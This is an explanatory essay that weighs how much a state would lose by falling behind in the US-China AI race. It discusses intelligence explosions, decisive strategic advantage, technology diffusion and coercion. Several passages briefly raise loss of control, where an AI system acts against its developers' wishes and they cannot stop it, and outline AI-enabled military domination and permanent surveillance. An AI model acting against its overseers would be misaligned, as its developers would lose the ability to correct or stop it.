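# How Much a State Would Lose by Losing the AI Race

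## What losing an AI race could mean for a state

The "AI race" usually means the competition between states, chiefly the United States and China, to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence. Many American officials believe that the state that comes second will lose far more than a market. On 13 September 2026, when a reporter asked whether the AI industry should slow down or face regulation, President Donald Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, ABC11, 2026). Four days earlier, Semafor's *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez 2026) quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that "nothing else would matter" if China won. Leading Democrats have used similar language. *The AI Race Isn't Real*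 (Arbel and Tokson 2026) quotes Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer's statement that an America behind China on AI "will fall behind everywhere", along with several similar remarks.

Trump was answering a question about slowing down, and people usually make the claim to argue against doing so. If second place is ruinous, they reason, a state should accept almost any risk to avoid it. The argument therefore depends on how much worse off the loser would be than it is now.

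### What it means to be behind

Law professors Arbel and Tokson object that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. The finish line in the space race was a flag on the Moon. In AI, they argue, a state could win a lasting victory only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening annihilation so credibly that the rival submits for good. Their objection to the metaphor is fair, but it leaves open the size of the loss, because a state can lose a great deal in a contest that never formally ends.

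The AI race has no finish line, so states can only be compared by how far ahead or behind they are, and describing that gap requires a few technical terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one takes enormous computing power, or "compute", which depends on the number and quality of a developer's specialised chips and the electricity available to run them. Training produces a large set of numbers, called the model's weights or parameters, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights secret and sell access to the model, while others publish them, in which case the model is said to have open weights. A rival without access to the weights can still learn from a model through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic,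 the American developer of the Claude models, which documented three Chinese companies using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges for this purpose.

A laggard, a state behind the leader that could still compete, may be months behind, in which case it gets something close to the leader's current model within the year. For example, OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind four months later.

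A state that is a generation behind lacks the means to produce a new class of capability that the leader is already using, and knowing that the capability is possible does not help much. Arbel and Tokson give two examples from outside AI, stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits on chips. Leads in both have lasted for decades because they depend on factories, capital and craft knowledge that a rival cannot easily copy.

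A state is shut out when it cannot get the technology at all, either because it lacks an essential input or because the leader forcibly prevents it. Losing access to one input does not always shut a state out. China cannot easily buy the newest training chips, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), but it can build on open-weight models that American laboratories trained on those chips.

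These gaps would matter less if they stayed constant, but they could widen, mainly through an intelligence explosion. This is a rapid rise in capability that occurs when AI systems help with the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, which then help more. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes this loop and suggests that it may extend to the design and manufacture of chips. According to the paper, the early stages are arguably already visible in the use of coding agents to develop AI. If the loop ran fast enough, a laggard that was months behind could fall a generation behind without slowing down.

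### Four grades of loss

The mildest loss a state could suffer is in sales and influence over technical standards. Its AI companies lose customers to the leader's, and engineers from the leader's companies write the technical rules that everyone else's products must follow. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 says that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards. China has been pursuing the same influence. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai, was announced at a conference there in July 2026. A leader can lose sales too. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), some American firms have moved work to Chinese models to save money, since open models match closed ones on several commercially valuable tasks at much lower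 prices. Arbel and Tokson think most of what is at stake in the race is this kind of commercial loss. They consider an American lead worth having but "not qualitatively different from a lead in any other globally competitive industry".

Lasting relative decline is harder to see from inside the country that suffers it. Suppose two economies start out equal, and AI lifts the leader's growth to 6 per cent a year while the laggard manages 3. After 24 years the laggard's economy has doubled, and its citizens may well be satisfied. The leader's economy has quadrupled, and with it the tax base that pays for laboratories, aid and warships. There is dispute over whether such a gap would close or keep widening, into what the research institute RAND calls a decisive economic advantage, and over how fast the change would come. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half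 of whom gave at least even odds that technological progress would become over ten times faster in the five years after AI outperformed people at most tasks. They also report the sceptics' reply that brilliant ideas still have to pass through procurement, production and everyday practice.

A laggard exposed to coercion keeps its government, borders and army, but the leader can hurt it badly with little harm to itself. If a country's banks, hospitals and air defences all ran on the leader's models, the leader could force it to sign a trade deal by giving thirty days' notice that access would end. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) anticipates that some nations will decline to build their own AI and rely on an ally's, which it compares to depending on another country's air power. Open weights offer some protection, because a government can keep running a model it has already downloaded, though it may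 still need the leader's chips and will want the leader's next model. Coercion can also be military. Mateusz, in an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, describes one leader that would be sure to win a war eventually but would suffer sizeable losses, and another that bargains from a privileged position but must still compromise. Either could extract a lot from a laggard without being able to rule it.

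Loss of independence is the gravest of the four, and the strongest statements about the race seem to refer to it. In this case the leader holds a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a superiority, technological or otherwise, "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who believe in such an advantage expect its holder to be able to neutralise every rival's defences at little expense or risk, halt all other AI programmes by threat or by force, and then maintain a world order that nobody can challenge. The leader would then decide whether the losing state could have an army or a research programme, and perhaps what sort of government it had.

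Bostrom's bar is very high, and people often use "decisive strategic advantage" for something well below it. Mateusz distinguishes a decisive advantage from merely being much more powerful, pointing out that the United States was stronger by every measure than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to impose the governments it wanted. The advantage is also relative to its time, as EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes, since a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might not do so today. Even the obvious historical candidate, the American atomic monopoly, is disputed. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of KatjaGrace's (2014) online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in the first year of its monopoly by bombing Soviet cities. Another doubted it, because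 the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and losing a few more cities would not have crippled it.

### The prize, the fall and the stakes

V is how much the winner gains over its present position, and L is how far the loser falls below its own. The stakes are V + L, the difference between coming first and coming second. Suppose a state is at 100 today, and would rise to 130 by winning or fall to 80 by losing. Then V is 30, L is 20 and the stakes are 50. The sum matters because a state deciding how hard to compete is weighing its chances of ending at 130 or at 80, and it may not be able to stay at 100 once its rival starts competing.

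Two people can agree on how much a state would gain by winning the AI race but disagree on how much it would lose by losing. Suppose the state's position today is 100 and both expect winning to raise it to 130. One expects losing to leave the state at 105, because its citizens will also benefit from medicines and software that AI makes possible abroad. For her, L, the loss relative to today, is minus 5, and the stakes, the gap between winning and losing, are 25. The other expects the loser to become a dependency, at 10. For him, L is 90 and the stakes are 120. Evidence about the benefits of winning cannot settle their disagreement, because they already agree on those.

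They may differ on how much a rival's strength counts against one's own. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a formula in which a state's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ (the Greek letter psi) is a "rivalry coefficient" greater than zero. If two states each begin with a capability of 10, the leader might reach 20 while the laggard reaches 12. With ψ at 0.1, each starts with a security of 9. The leader rises to 18.8 and the laggard to 10, so V, the leader's gain, is 9.8 and L, the laggard's loss, is minus 1. With ψ at 0.5, each starts at 5. The leader rises to 14 and the laggard drops to 2, so V is 9 and L is 3. The capabilities are the same in both cases and the leader gains almost as much in the second, but the laggard loses more than half its security instead of gaining slightly.

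Formal models of AI races often combine V and L into one number. An early example is the 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. Its "enmity" term runs from 0, where a competitor values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as disaster. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure in a model of two states. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W runs from 0, where the loser shares fully in the benefits, to 1, where it faces subordination.

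W corresponds to the stakes, but L cannot be worked out from W alone. If W is 0.7, the loser ends up at 0.3. A state whose position today is also worth 0.3 would lose nothing by losing the race and gain 0.7 by winning it. If its position today is worth 0.9, it would lose 0.6 or gain 0.1. A state content with its position and one that is not could therefore face the same W and mean quite different things by "we cannot afford to lose". Roussel and colleagues use a separate variable for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it. L excludes that harm because it would affect winner and loser alike.

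### Coming second and not competing

L is how much a state loses by competing and coming second. People arguing about the race regularly confuse this with how much a state loses by not competing at all. A state that never competed depends on what others choose to sell or publish. A state in second place has its own laboratories, engineers, data centres and models, so it can copy the leader, bargain with it and defend itself against some of what it does.

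In the example above, second place was worth 80. If a state that stayed out would end up at 60, then trying and failing leaves it 20 better off, before subtracting the cost of the attempt. If a friendly leader would supply the abstainer so well that it also ended up at 80, the only benefit of trying would be the chance of winning. Debates about pausing AI development often confuse coming second with staying out. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, saying that a one-sided moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may be true, but a country that paused for a year and kept its chips and researchers would be a laggard able to resume, and much better placed than one that had never built anything.

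In December 2026 the United States leads, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the most capable public models. China is second, some months behind, and has the best open-weight models.

Losing the AI race would hurt some states more than others. If China or the United States lost, it would still have a huge home market, an AI industry, and nuclear forces built to retaliate after an attack, so it could lose its independence only if AI somehow made those forces useless. A middle power such as Canada or Brazil, which has international influence but little prospect of matching either superpower, has few sales of frontier models to lose. But it is much more exposed to coercion, and how much that could hurt it depends heavily on whether the leader is an ally and whether good models remain free to download.

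## The case that second place would be ruinous

People who expect the loser of the AI race to lose its independence usually rely on some version of an argument with four premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research, so the leader's advantage grows.
2. The leader can convert that advantage into military or economic power.
3. The leader can use that power before its rivals respond.
4. The result lasts.

If all four hold, L could be almost everything a state has. If the lead grows and brings power, but the leader cannot use that power in time, the laggard becomes relatively poorer and easier to coerce but still governs itself.

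Believers in the argument need not be sure of every step. If each premise has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 24 per cent. If a state would fall from 100 to 10 in that case, the possibility represents an average loss of nearly 22 points, slightly more than the 20 points lost in a certain fall from 100 to 80.

### Why a lead might grow

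Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, president of the American defence technology company Anduril, on how AI differs from earlier arms races. If the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in intercontinental missiles, the United States could have caught up by building missiles faster. In AI, the leader improves faster than its rivals because better AI helps to build the next AI, so Brose thinks it may be "impossible for you to ever catch up" after falling behind.

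The capability gap can widen even if the laggard never falls further behind in time. If the laggard is always exactly a year behind and capability doubles every year, the leader is always twice as capable. But the gap widens if each doubling takes less time than the last, so that the leader fits one doubling into the first year, two into the second, four into the third and eight into the fourth.

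| End of year | Steady: leader | Steady: laggard | Gap | Accelerating: leader | Accelerating: laggard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 times | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 times | 8 | 2 | 4 times |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 times | 128 | 8 | 16 times |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 2 times | 32,768 | 128 | 256 times |

In the accelerating case, the laggard becomes sixteen times more capable in the fourth year, yet it falls from a sixteenth of the leader's level to a 256th. To stay within a factor of two of the leader during that year, it would have to be no more than about six weeks behind.

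How much a 256-fold gap matters depends on what the numbers measure, since a country that can write 256 times as much software does not have 256 times as many warships. The gap also closes if progress levels off. If the leader gets stuck at 32,768 at the end of the fourth year, the laggard reaches the same level a year later. So a fixed lag gives the leader great superiority for about as long as the lag itself. The laggard will never recover only if progress keeps accelerating indefinitely or the leader does something decisive while it is ahead.

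The lag could also grow if the leader does research faster. Avi Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese one. Doubling the number of AI researchers and experiments does not double the pace of discovery, so he thinks the 3.5-fold advantage might make research about 1.9 times faster when the two laboratories' models are equally good. If they started level and kept those speeds for a year, the Chinese laboratory would need almost eleven more months to get to where the American one was at the end of that year. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, describes the same process, in which more compute allows more experiments, the experiments turn up better methods, and the resulting models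 help to build their successors. The company puts the current American lead at "at least several months" and believes that tighter controls on chips and distillation could extend it to between 12 and 24 months.

This premise holds only if AI does enough AI research for improvements in AI to speed up that research noticeably. It also requires that further advances don't become harder to find so quickly that the speed-up is cancelled, and that a shortage of chips doesn't delay experiments. Dario Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that progress has been "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei can see its research from the inside, but the size of the effect across the industry is disputed.

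The leader also has to keep its advances to itself. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can absorb most of it overnight by stealing weights, copying algorithmic secrets or distilling American models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, raised the same worry in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought American laboratories were so insecure that China could steal a model able to do AI research and use it to start its own intelligence explosion, perhaps a faster one because China would take fewer precautions. Theft would undermine the idea that leads grow by themselves, but second place would be no safer, since the thief might become the leader.

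### From better models to more power

The American-led coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 barely matched the Iraqi army, then the fourth largest in the world, in numbers of troops and tanks. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner uses the war to show how much advantage a technological lead of 20 to 30 years gives. He stresses that the coalition's technology, which included guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, was not unfathomable.

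He then asks what would happen if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human scientists, compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to the coalition's lead of twenty or thirty.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made a related argument in 2019, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, answering people who expected AI to progress too gradually for anyone to dominate. He granted them continuous growth spread over many competing projects, as in the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still gave at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage. At that speed, a gap between competitors that would have been trivial in 1850 could be enormous, because thirty years of progress would take three years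 at ten times the historical pace and less than four months at a hundred times.

But the coalition in 1991 had already built its weapons and trained its troops to use them. An AI that can design a better missile still needs a factory to make it. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) complains that talk of a Chinese lead leaves out most of what an army needs, including minerals, energy, engineers, supply chains and a way to move equipment to the battlefield. He also asks which capability the lead refers to. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while China uses AI in more of its factories and vehicles.

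Aschenbrenner answers that AI would build the factories too. Once AI solves robotics, he expects robots to build more robot factories, economic growth to reach tens of per cent a year, and the leader's output to far exceed everyone else's within a decade at most. This claim is much stronger than the one about research, because it requires physical industry to grow almost as explosively as software.

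Anthropic relies on the narrower claim that a government can field a new capability in autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms "in weeks, not years". This is quite believable for an attack that needs only computers. It is also believable for drones that an army already owns and can update, but a new model cannot improve drones that nobody has built. Anthropic concedes that China could offset weaker models by adopting AI faster across its economy and security services.

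The number of AI systems a state can run may matter as much as how good each one is. Parrack argues that even if American and Chinese models were equally capable, nine times the compute would let the United States run nine times as many AI workers, enough to set several defenders against every Chinese attacker. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times more compute left than China for everything else. A state with the second-best models could therefore still be the stronger AI power if it had more chips.

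### Acting in time

A temporary lead brings domination only if its holder can use it before it runs out. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that this depends largely on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the change takes hours or days, the first project will probably finish before any other has begun. If it takes decades, several projects will probably advance together, with none able to dominate the rest. If it takes months or years, either could happen, depending on how far apart the projects were at the start.

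Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months could be decisive" in a rapid intelligence explosion, because those months might separate roughly human-level systems from greatly superhuman ones. The leader might not have to wait for its robot factories. He imagines it shutting down an enemy's forces by hacking, or using small drone swarms to threaten to kill the enemy's officials. He also argues that better sensors could find missile submarines, and that tiny drones could sabotage nuclear weapons before their owner could fire them. The most contested point in the argument is whether any of this would work against a nuclear-armed state, since a few surviving weapons could make the attempt catastrophic for the attacker.

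Events in 2026 offer a smaller example of how much a short lead can matter. In April, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and combine them into working attacks. According to Anthropic, the developers of Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The company argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. That would be a real loss from coming second by even a few months, though much less severe than being unable to resist the leader.

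A rival that sees the danger coming also has reasons to act early. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call the leader's prize a "strategic monopoly" on power. They think a state with sole possession of superintelligence could dominate the others, and they compare it to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But they doubt that other states would let a project get that far, and expect them to sabotage one that comes close.

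The leader must also be willing to use its advantage, and the United States did not try to rule the world during its atomic monopoly. Bostrom attributed this restraint to factors that might not hold back a superintelligent AI, including governments' uncertainty about success and difficulty coordinating their own institutions. However, most of those factors would still apply to a government that controls its AI. A state that fell behind could be at the leader's mercy for years and suffer little, although few defence ministries would count on that.

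### Making the result permanent

Empires have usually declined because their rivals caught up, their subjects rebelled or their own generals turned on them. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could remove nearly all of these dangers. A ruler with perfectly obedient robot soldiers and police would not have to fear a coup, and AI systems could examine every citizen for signs of disloyalty. If the ruler could also stop other countries from building advanced AI, no rival could catch up.

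Anthropic describes a gentler way for a lead to last. Countries prefer to ally with the strongest AI power and buy its products, which enlarges its market. Its laboratories attract the best scientists, and the larger coalition writes the rules. The lead could last a long time this way, but it depends on customers and allies who are free to leave. In Anthropic's own pessimistic scenario, Chinese firms win markets around the world with second-tier models that are cheap and good enough.

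To make its lead permanent by force, the leader would have to stop every serious rival from ever recovering and trust the AI that did the policing. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, geography and alliances. If it did not, the danger would be losing control of the AI rather than losing to a rival.

### Conquest or unfavourable rules

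People who warn against coming second fear different things. Aschenbrenner thinks the survival of the free world is at stake and that the losing side could lose its independence for good. In the September essay, as Bauschard quotes it, Amodei writes that if China's projects led and kept control of their AI, they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies". Anthropic's *2028*, published four months earlier, puts more weight on who sets the rules for AI and on the spread of automated repression. Like Arbel and Tokson, it rejects the idea that the race has a finish line.

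The paper's pessimistic scenario is also milder than the company's introduction to it suggests. The company writes there of China "even overtaking America", but in the scenario Chinese models are still a few months behind in 2028. China gains because it adopts AI faster, breaks into more foreign networks and sells cheap systems abroad. The United States loses the benefit of its lead and some of its security, but its models stay ahead, so the scenario is little evidence of how much it would lose by coming second.

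The optimistic scenario is more informative about what a state would lose by coming second, because China loses the race in it. American laboratories release capabilities in 2028 that Chinese companies don't have until 2029 or 2030, and those companies sell their AI to few countries outside a small group of autocracies. The United States gains leverage over China on trade and AI governance. China would suffer lost sales, relative decline and some exposure to coercion, but it would keep its government and its army.

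Fear of conquest implies a much larger L than fear of living under another country's rules. The people who warn against coming second also disagree about what to do. Brose concludes that the United States must be careful but cannot slow down. Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly to leave time for safety work, since a country can delay six months and stay ahead if its lead is two years, but not if it is two months. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) repeats that authoritarian states must not build AI first and also calls for laws to limit the speed of development.

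Someone can think defeat would be terrible without favoring maximum speed. Parrack thinks the United States has enough of an advantage in compute to slow its research and still stay ahead, because it could match China's research with a fraction of its chips. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, goes further. Speaking for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo went on to lead, he wants the United States to pause AI research at once and seek an agreement with China. He would resume development only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

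### Who gains from the argument

Many of the people who warn about losing to China make money from efforts to prevent it. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026) accuses the American government and large technology companies of using fear of China to sell the expansion of AI to a sceptical public. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the details. Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with two others, ran the data company Scale AI when he bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his essay, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

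Companies have also cited the race to argue against regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the government's AI Action Plan and invoked it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

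A company that calls for a slowdown can also draw suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed that everyone slow down. Karpf makes this point even while granting that Amodei's concern is genuine, because he mainly objects to letting the industry regulate itself.

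The usual reply is that an argument can be sound even if the person making it stands to gain. Who owns shares in a sensor company, for example, does not affect whether its sensors can find a submarine. Transformer itself accepts that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns. It also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic and has funded think tanks that helped to shape American policy on China, so the two sides cannot be neatly separated by their interests.

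The companies' interests also don't all favor the same policy. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology. And Bostrom published *Superintelligence* before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

A speaker's motives matter more when outsiders can't check the claim. Transformer recounts that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash programme to build human-level AI, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Much of the best information on how much AI is speeding up AI research is now inside companies that benefit if governments believe the effect is large. That is a reason to ask for measurements that outsiders can check and to give less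 weight to executives' general impressions.

Transformer also doubts that China is racing towards superintelligence. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. If that reflects Beijing's real priorities, the United States is less likely to come second, though the harm from coming second might be just as great.

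## The case that second place is survivable

Someone can expect AI to transform the world and still think that a state that fell behind would keep its independence, because the argument that it would be ruined fails if any one of its four premises is false. Some writers dispute the premise that the leader can act before its rivals respond. They argue that countries gain power from a technology by using it widely, which takes years and which countries that did not invent it can also do. Others dispute the premise that the leader can convert better AI into military or economic power. Still others reject the assumption, which underlies the whole argument, that one state will lead in everything that matters.

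People who fear coming second reply that the slow spread of earlier technologies may be a poor guide to AI because AI, unlike the steam engine, may invent better versions of itself.

### Inventing a technology and using it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that states rise by spreading general-purpose technologies through their whole economies. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, keeps improving, has uses in most industries, and pays off fully only after people reorganise their work around it. Ding disagrees with an older view, in which the winner is the country that dominates the newest industries and collects the profits. He thinks those profits matter less than productivity gains across thousands of ordinary firms. Those gains depend on a country's institutions, especially on whether they train large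 numbers of competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

In the late nineteenth century the United States overtook Britain as the leading industrial economy. Ding credits machine tools, such as the lathes and milling machines that cut metal to shape. American manufacturers used them to make interchangeable parts, and the practice spread from one industry to the next until it raised productivity across the economy. The older view credits new science-based industries such as chemicals, but Germany was the stronger innovator there. Ding finds a similar pattern in the 1980s, when many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them. Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics, but American businesses adopted computers faster and more widely, and the United States stayed ahead.

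If AI follows this pattern, a state could come second in building models and still end up stronger than the leader. A state that was slow to adopt AI would lose ground, as Britain did. But Britain's decline relative to the United States took several decades, and it kept its independence. The United States was fairly friendly, though, so Britain's experience is weak evidence of what a hostile leader would do.

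A lagging state must also be able to get the technology. American factories could buy or copy machine tools no matter who had invented them. A state that is months behind in AI, or that can download good open-weight models, is in much the same position, but a state that is shut out of the technology has nothing to adopt.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI. They separate the invention of a method from innovation, which means making products with it, and from diffusion, in which people take up those products and adapt their work to them. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, building a better language model is invention, using it in a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading many law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. A laboratory can build the model without anyone's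 permission, but diffusion requires partners to trust the tool, insurers to cover its mistakes and courts to accept work that lawyers did with it.

*AGI is not a milestone* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that matches people across a wide variety of tasks, would not change this, because industries would still need many complementary innovations before AGI made them much more productive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to spread only as fast as people and societies adapt. If they are right, a state that learned a rival had built AGI would have years to respond before the rival's economy pulled far ahead.

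How far wide adoption can make up for worse models depends on how much worse they are, because adoption cannot go above 100 per cent, while capability has no obvious limit. Suppose the leader's AI raises the output of any firm that uses it by 40 per cent, and firms producing a quarter of the country's output use it. The laggard's AI adds only 30 per cent, but firms producing half of the laggard's output use it. The leader's economy gains 10 per cent and the laggard's gains 15. Now suppose the leader's AI improves until it triples a firm's output, while the laggard's does not improve at all. With the same quarter of the economy using it, the leader gains 50 per cent. The laggard could gain at most 30, even if every firm used its AI.

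Self-improvement matters a great deal to this argument. Narayanan and Kapoor say in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that their thesis would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. For example, a hospital will not adopt a treatment before the trials finish, however quickly an AI devised it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that they move too easily from the claim that impacts arrive gradually to the claim that AI resembles earlier technologies, and says that impacts may be gradual only "at first".

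Some earlier technologies also helped improve themselves, so the history is less one-sided than the objection suggests. Machine tools made parts for other machine tools, and engineers have long used computers to design better chips. But people had to think of each improvement and fit the new machines into each workplace, which is why Ding gives so much weight to training. If AI could do the engineers' work, a leader with poor technical schools could run more copies of its models instead of training more engineers, and so could a laggard whose models were nearly as good. AI that speeds up its own adoption would therefore weaken Ding's historical comparison, but it wouldn't necessarily make second place more dangerous.

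The adoption argument is strongest for the civilian economy, where millions of people have to change how they work. It is much weaker where one organisation can decide to use a new system and needs only computers to do so. AI companies can use a new model for AI research the day they finish it, so slow adoption elsewhere would not stop their lead from growing. A spy agency can likewise use a new system to break into a foreign network without waiting for other organisations to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor's original paper does not cover military AI, although the worst losses a state might suffer by falling behind are military.

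### What a state could do with AGI

Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, grants much more to the other side. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), he assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and asks how having it would change the balance between the United States and China. He answers that the state with AGI would still have to apply it. The AI would have to do specific valuable tasks, and do them cost-effectively compared with the other options. He thinks that turning the capability into power could sometimes prove impossible.

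The two conditions are easy to overlook because an AI can be impressive without meeting them. An AI that plans supply convoys as well as the best staff officer adds little to an army that already has good officers but is short of trucks. An AI that can replace one intelligence analyst is of limited use if running it costs more than employing ten.

Stokes proposes five mechanisms through which AGI could shift power between the two countries. The most familiar is faster economic growth and greater productive capacity. By itself, this would leave the laggard relatively poorer, though it might still gain from trade. The size of the effect depends on whether a shortage of skilled thinking is what limits production. Even with perfect plans for a railway, a country may be unable to build it for lack of steel or the consent of the people who live along the route.

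AGI could also give a state more influence over the information people around the world receive. If most of the world asked one country's AI systems about politics and history, that country could shape the answers. A laggard can limit this influence by restricting foreign services or offering its own. Stokes wants the United States to give other countries alternatives that are compatible with democracy, which suggests he expects them to have a choice.

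New military capabilities are the most direct threat to the independence of a state that falls behind. They are also where the leader's failure to turn its AI lead into military power would matter most, since new weapons, unlike software attacks, take time to build and test.

The last two mechanisms are large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and the political effects of AGI. Either could weaken the state that gets AGI first. If AI put millions of people out of work in the leading country, its government might spend the next decade dealing with unrest, while the laggard could watch and prepare. Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society and protect social cohesion. A loss of control, by contrast, would probably harm the laggard too.

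Stokes still recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The second recommendation would be pointless if a state with AGI could immediately dominate one without it. Stokes seems to think that coming second would be dangerous but that the laggard would have time to respond.

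Self-improvement would make conversion easier. A system that is too expensive this year may be cheap next year, and its successor may do useful tasks that it cannot. Stokes is also writing about human-level AI, whereas Aschenbrenner's predictions are about superintelligence, which might find ways around shortages that would stop a human planner. Obstacles such as price and unreliability would then only delay the leader. Shortages of minerals or land, political opposition and an enemy's reactions would probably last longer. The difficulty of conversion would therefore give a laggard time, and a state six months behind would need much less of it than one ten years behind.

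### More than one contest

Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the AI competition is splitting into several. He distinguishes between developing the most advanced models, controlling computing infrastructure, influencing which technologies and standards the world uses, and integrating AI into physical things such as robots, factories and weapons. He points out that an edge in one does not automatically bring an advantage in the others.

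When he wrote, in January 2026, the United States was clearly ahead in frontier AI and compute. He put American firms' share of the world's AI compute at roughly 70 per cent and Chinese firms' at around 10. But he thought the best American models were already only marginally different from the best Chinese ones for translating documents, writing routine code and running customer service chatbots. China had also taken the lead in bringing AI into high-tech manufacturing, according to an article in Foreign Affairs (2025). A Xiaomi factory in Beijing, for example, uses more than 700 AI-guided robots and produces an electric car every 76 seconds on average.

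Kahl thinks the most plausible result is "asymmetric" AI bipolarity. American firms would lead in advanced AI services, while Chinese firms would spread cheaper, slightly less advanced technology around the world and apply AI to machines and infrastructure. In December 2025, President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell its second most powerful chip to approved Chinese customers, which Kahl expected to make this result more likely.

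Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, divide the competition into races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organisations, to bring it into the economy while managing the disruption, and to shape the global AI ecosystem, along with a race to the bottom. A state could lose one of these races and win another. The United States and China may also want different things. Hass (2026), in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, notes that private investment drives much of American AI innovation while state planning drives China's, and that the idea of a race oversimplifies their goals.

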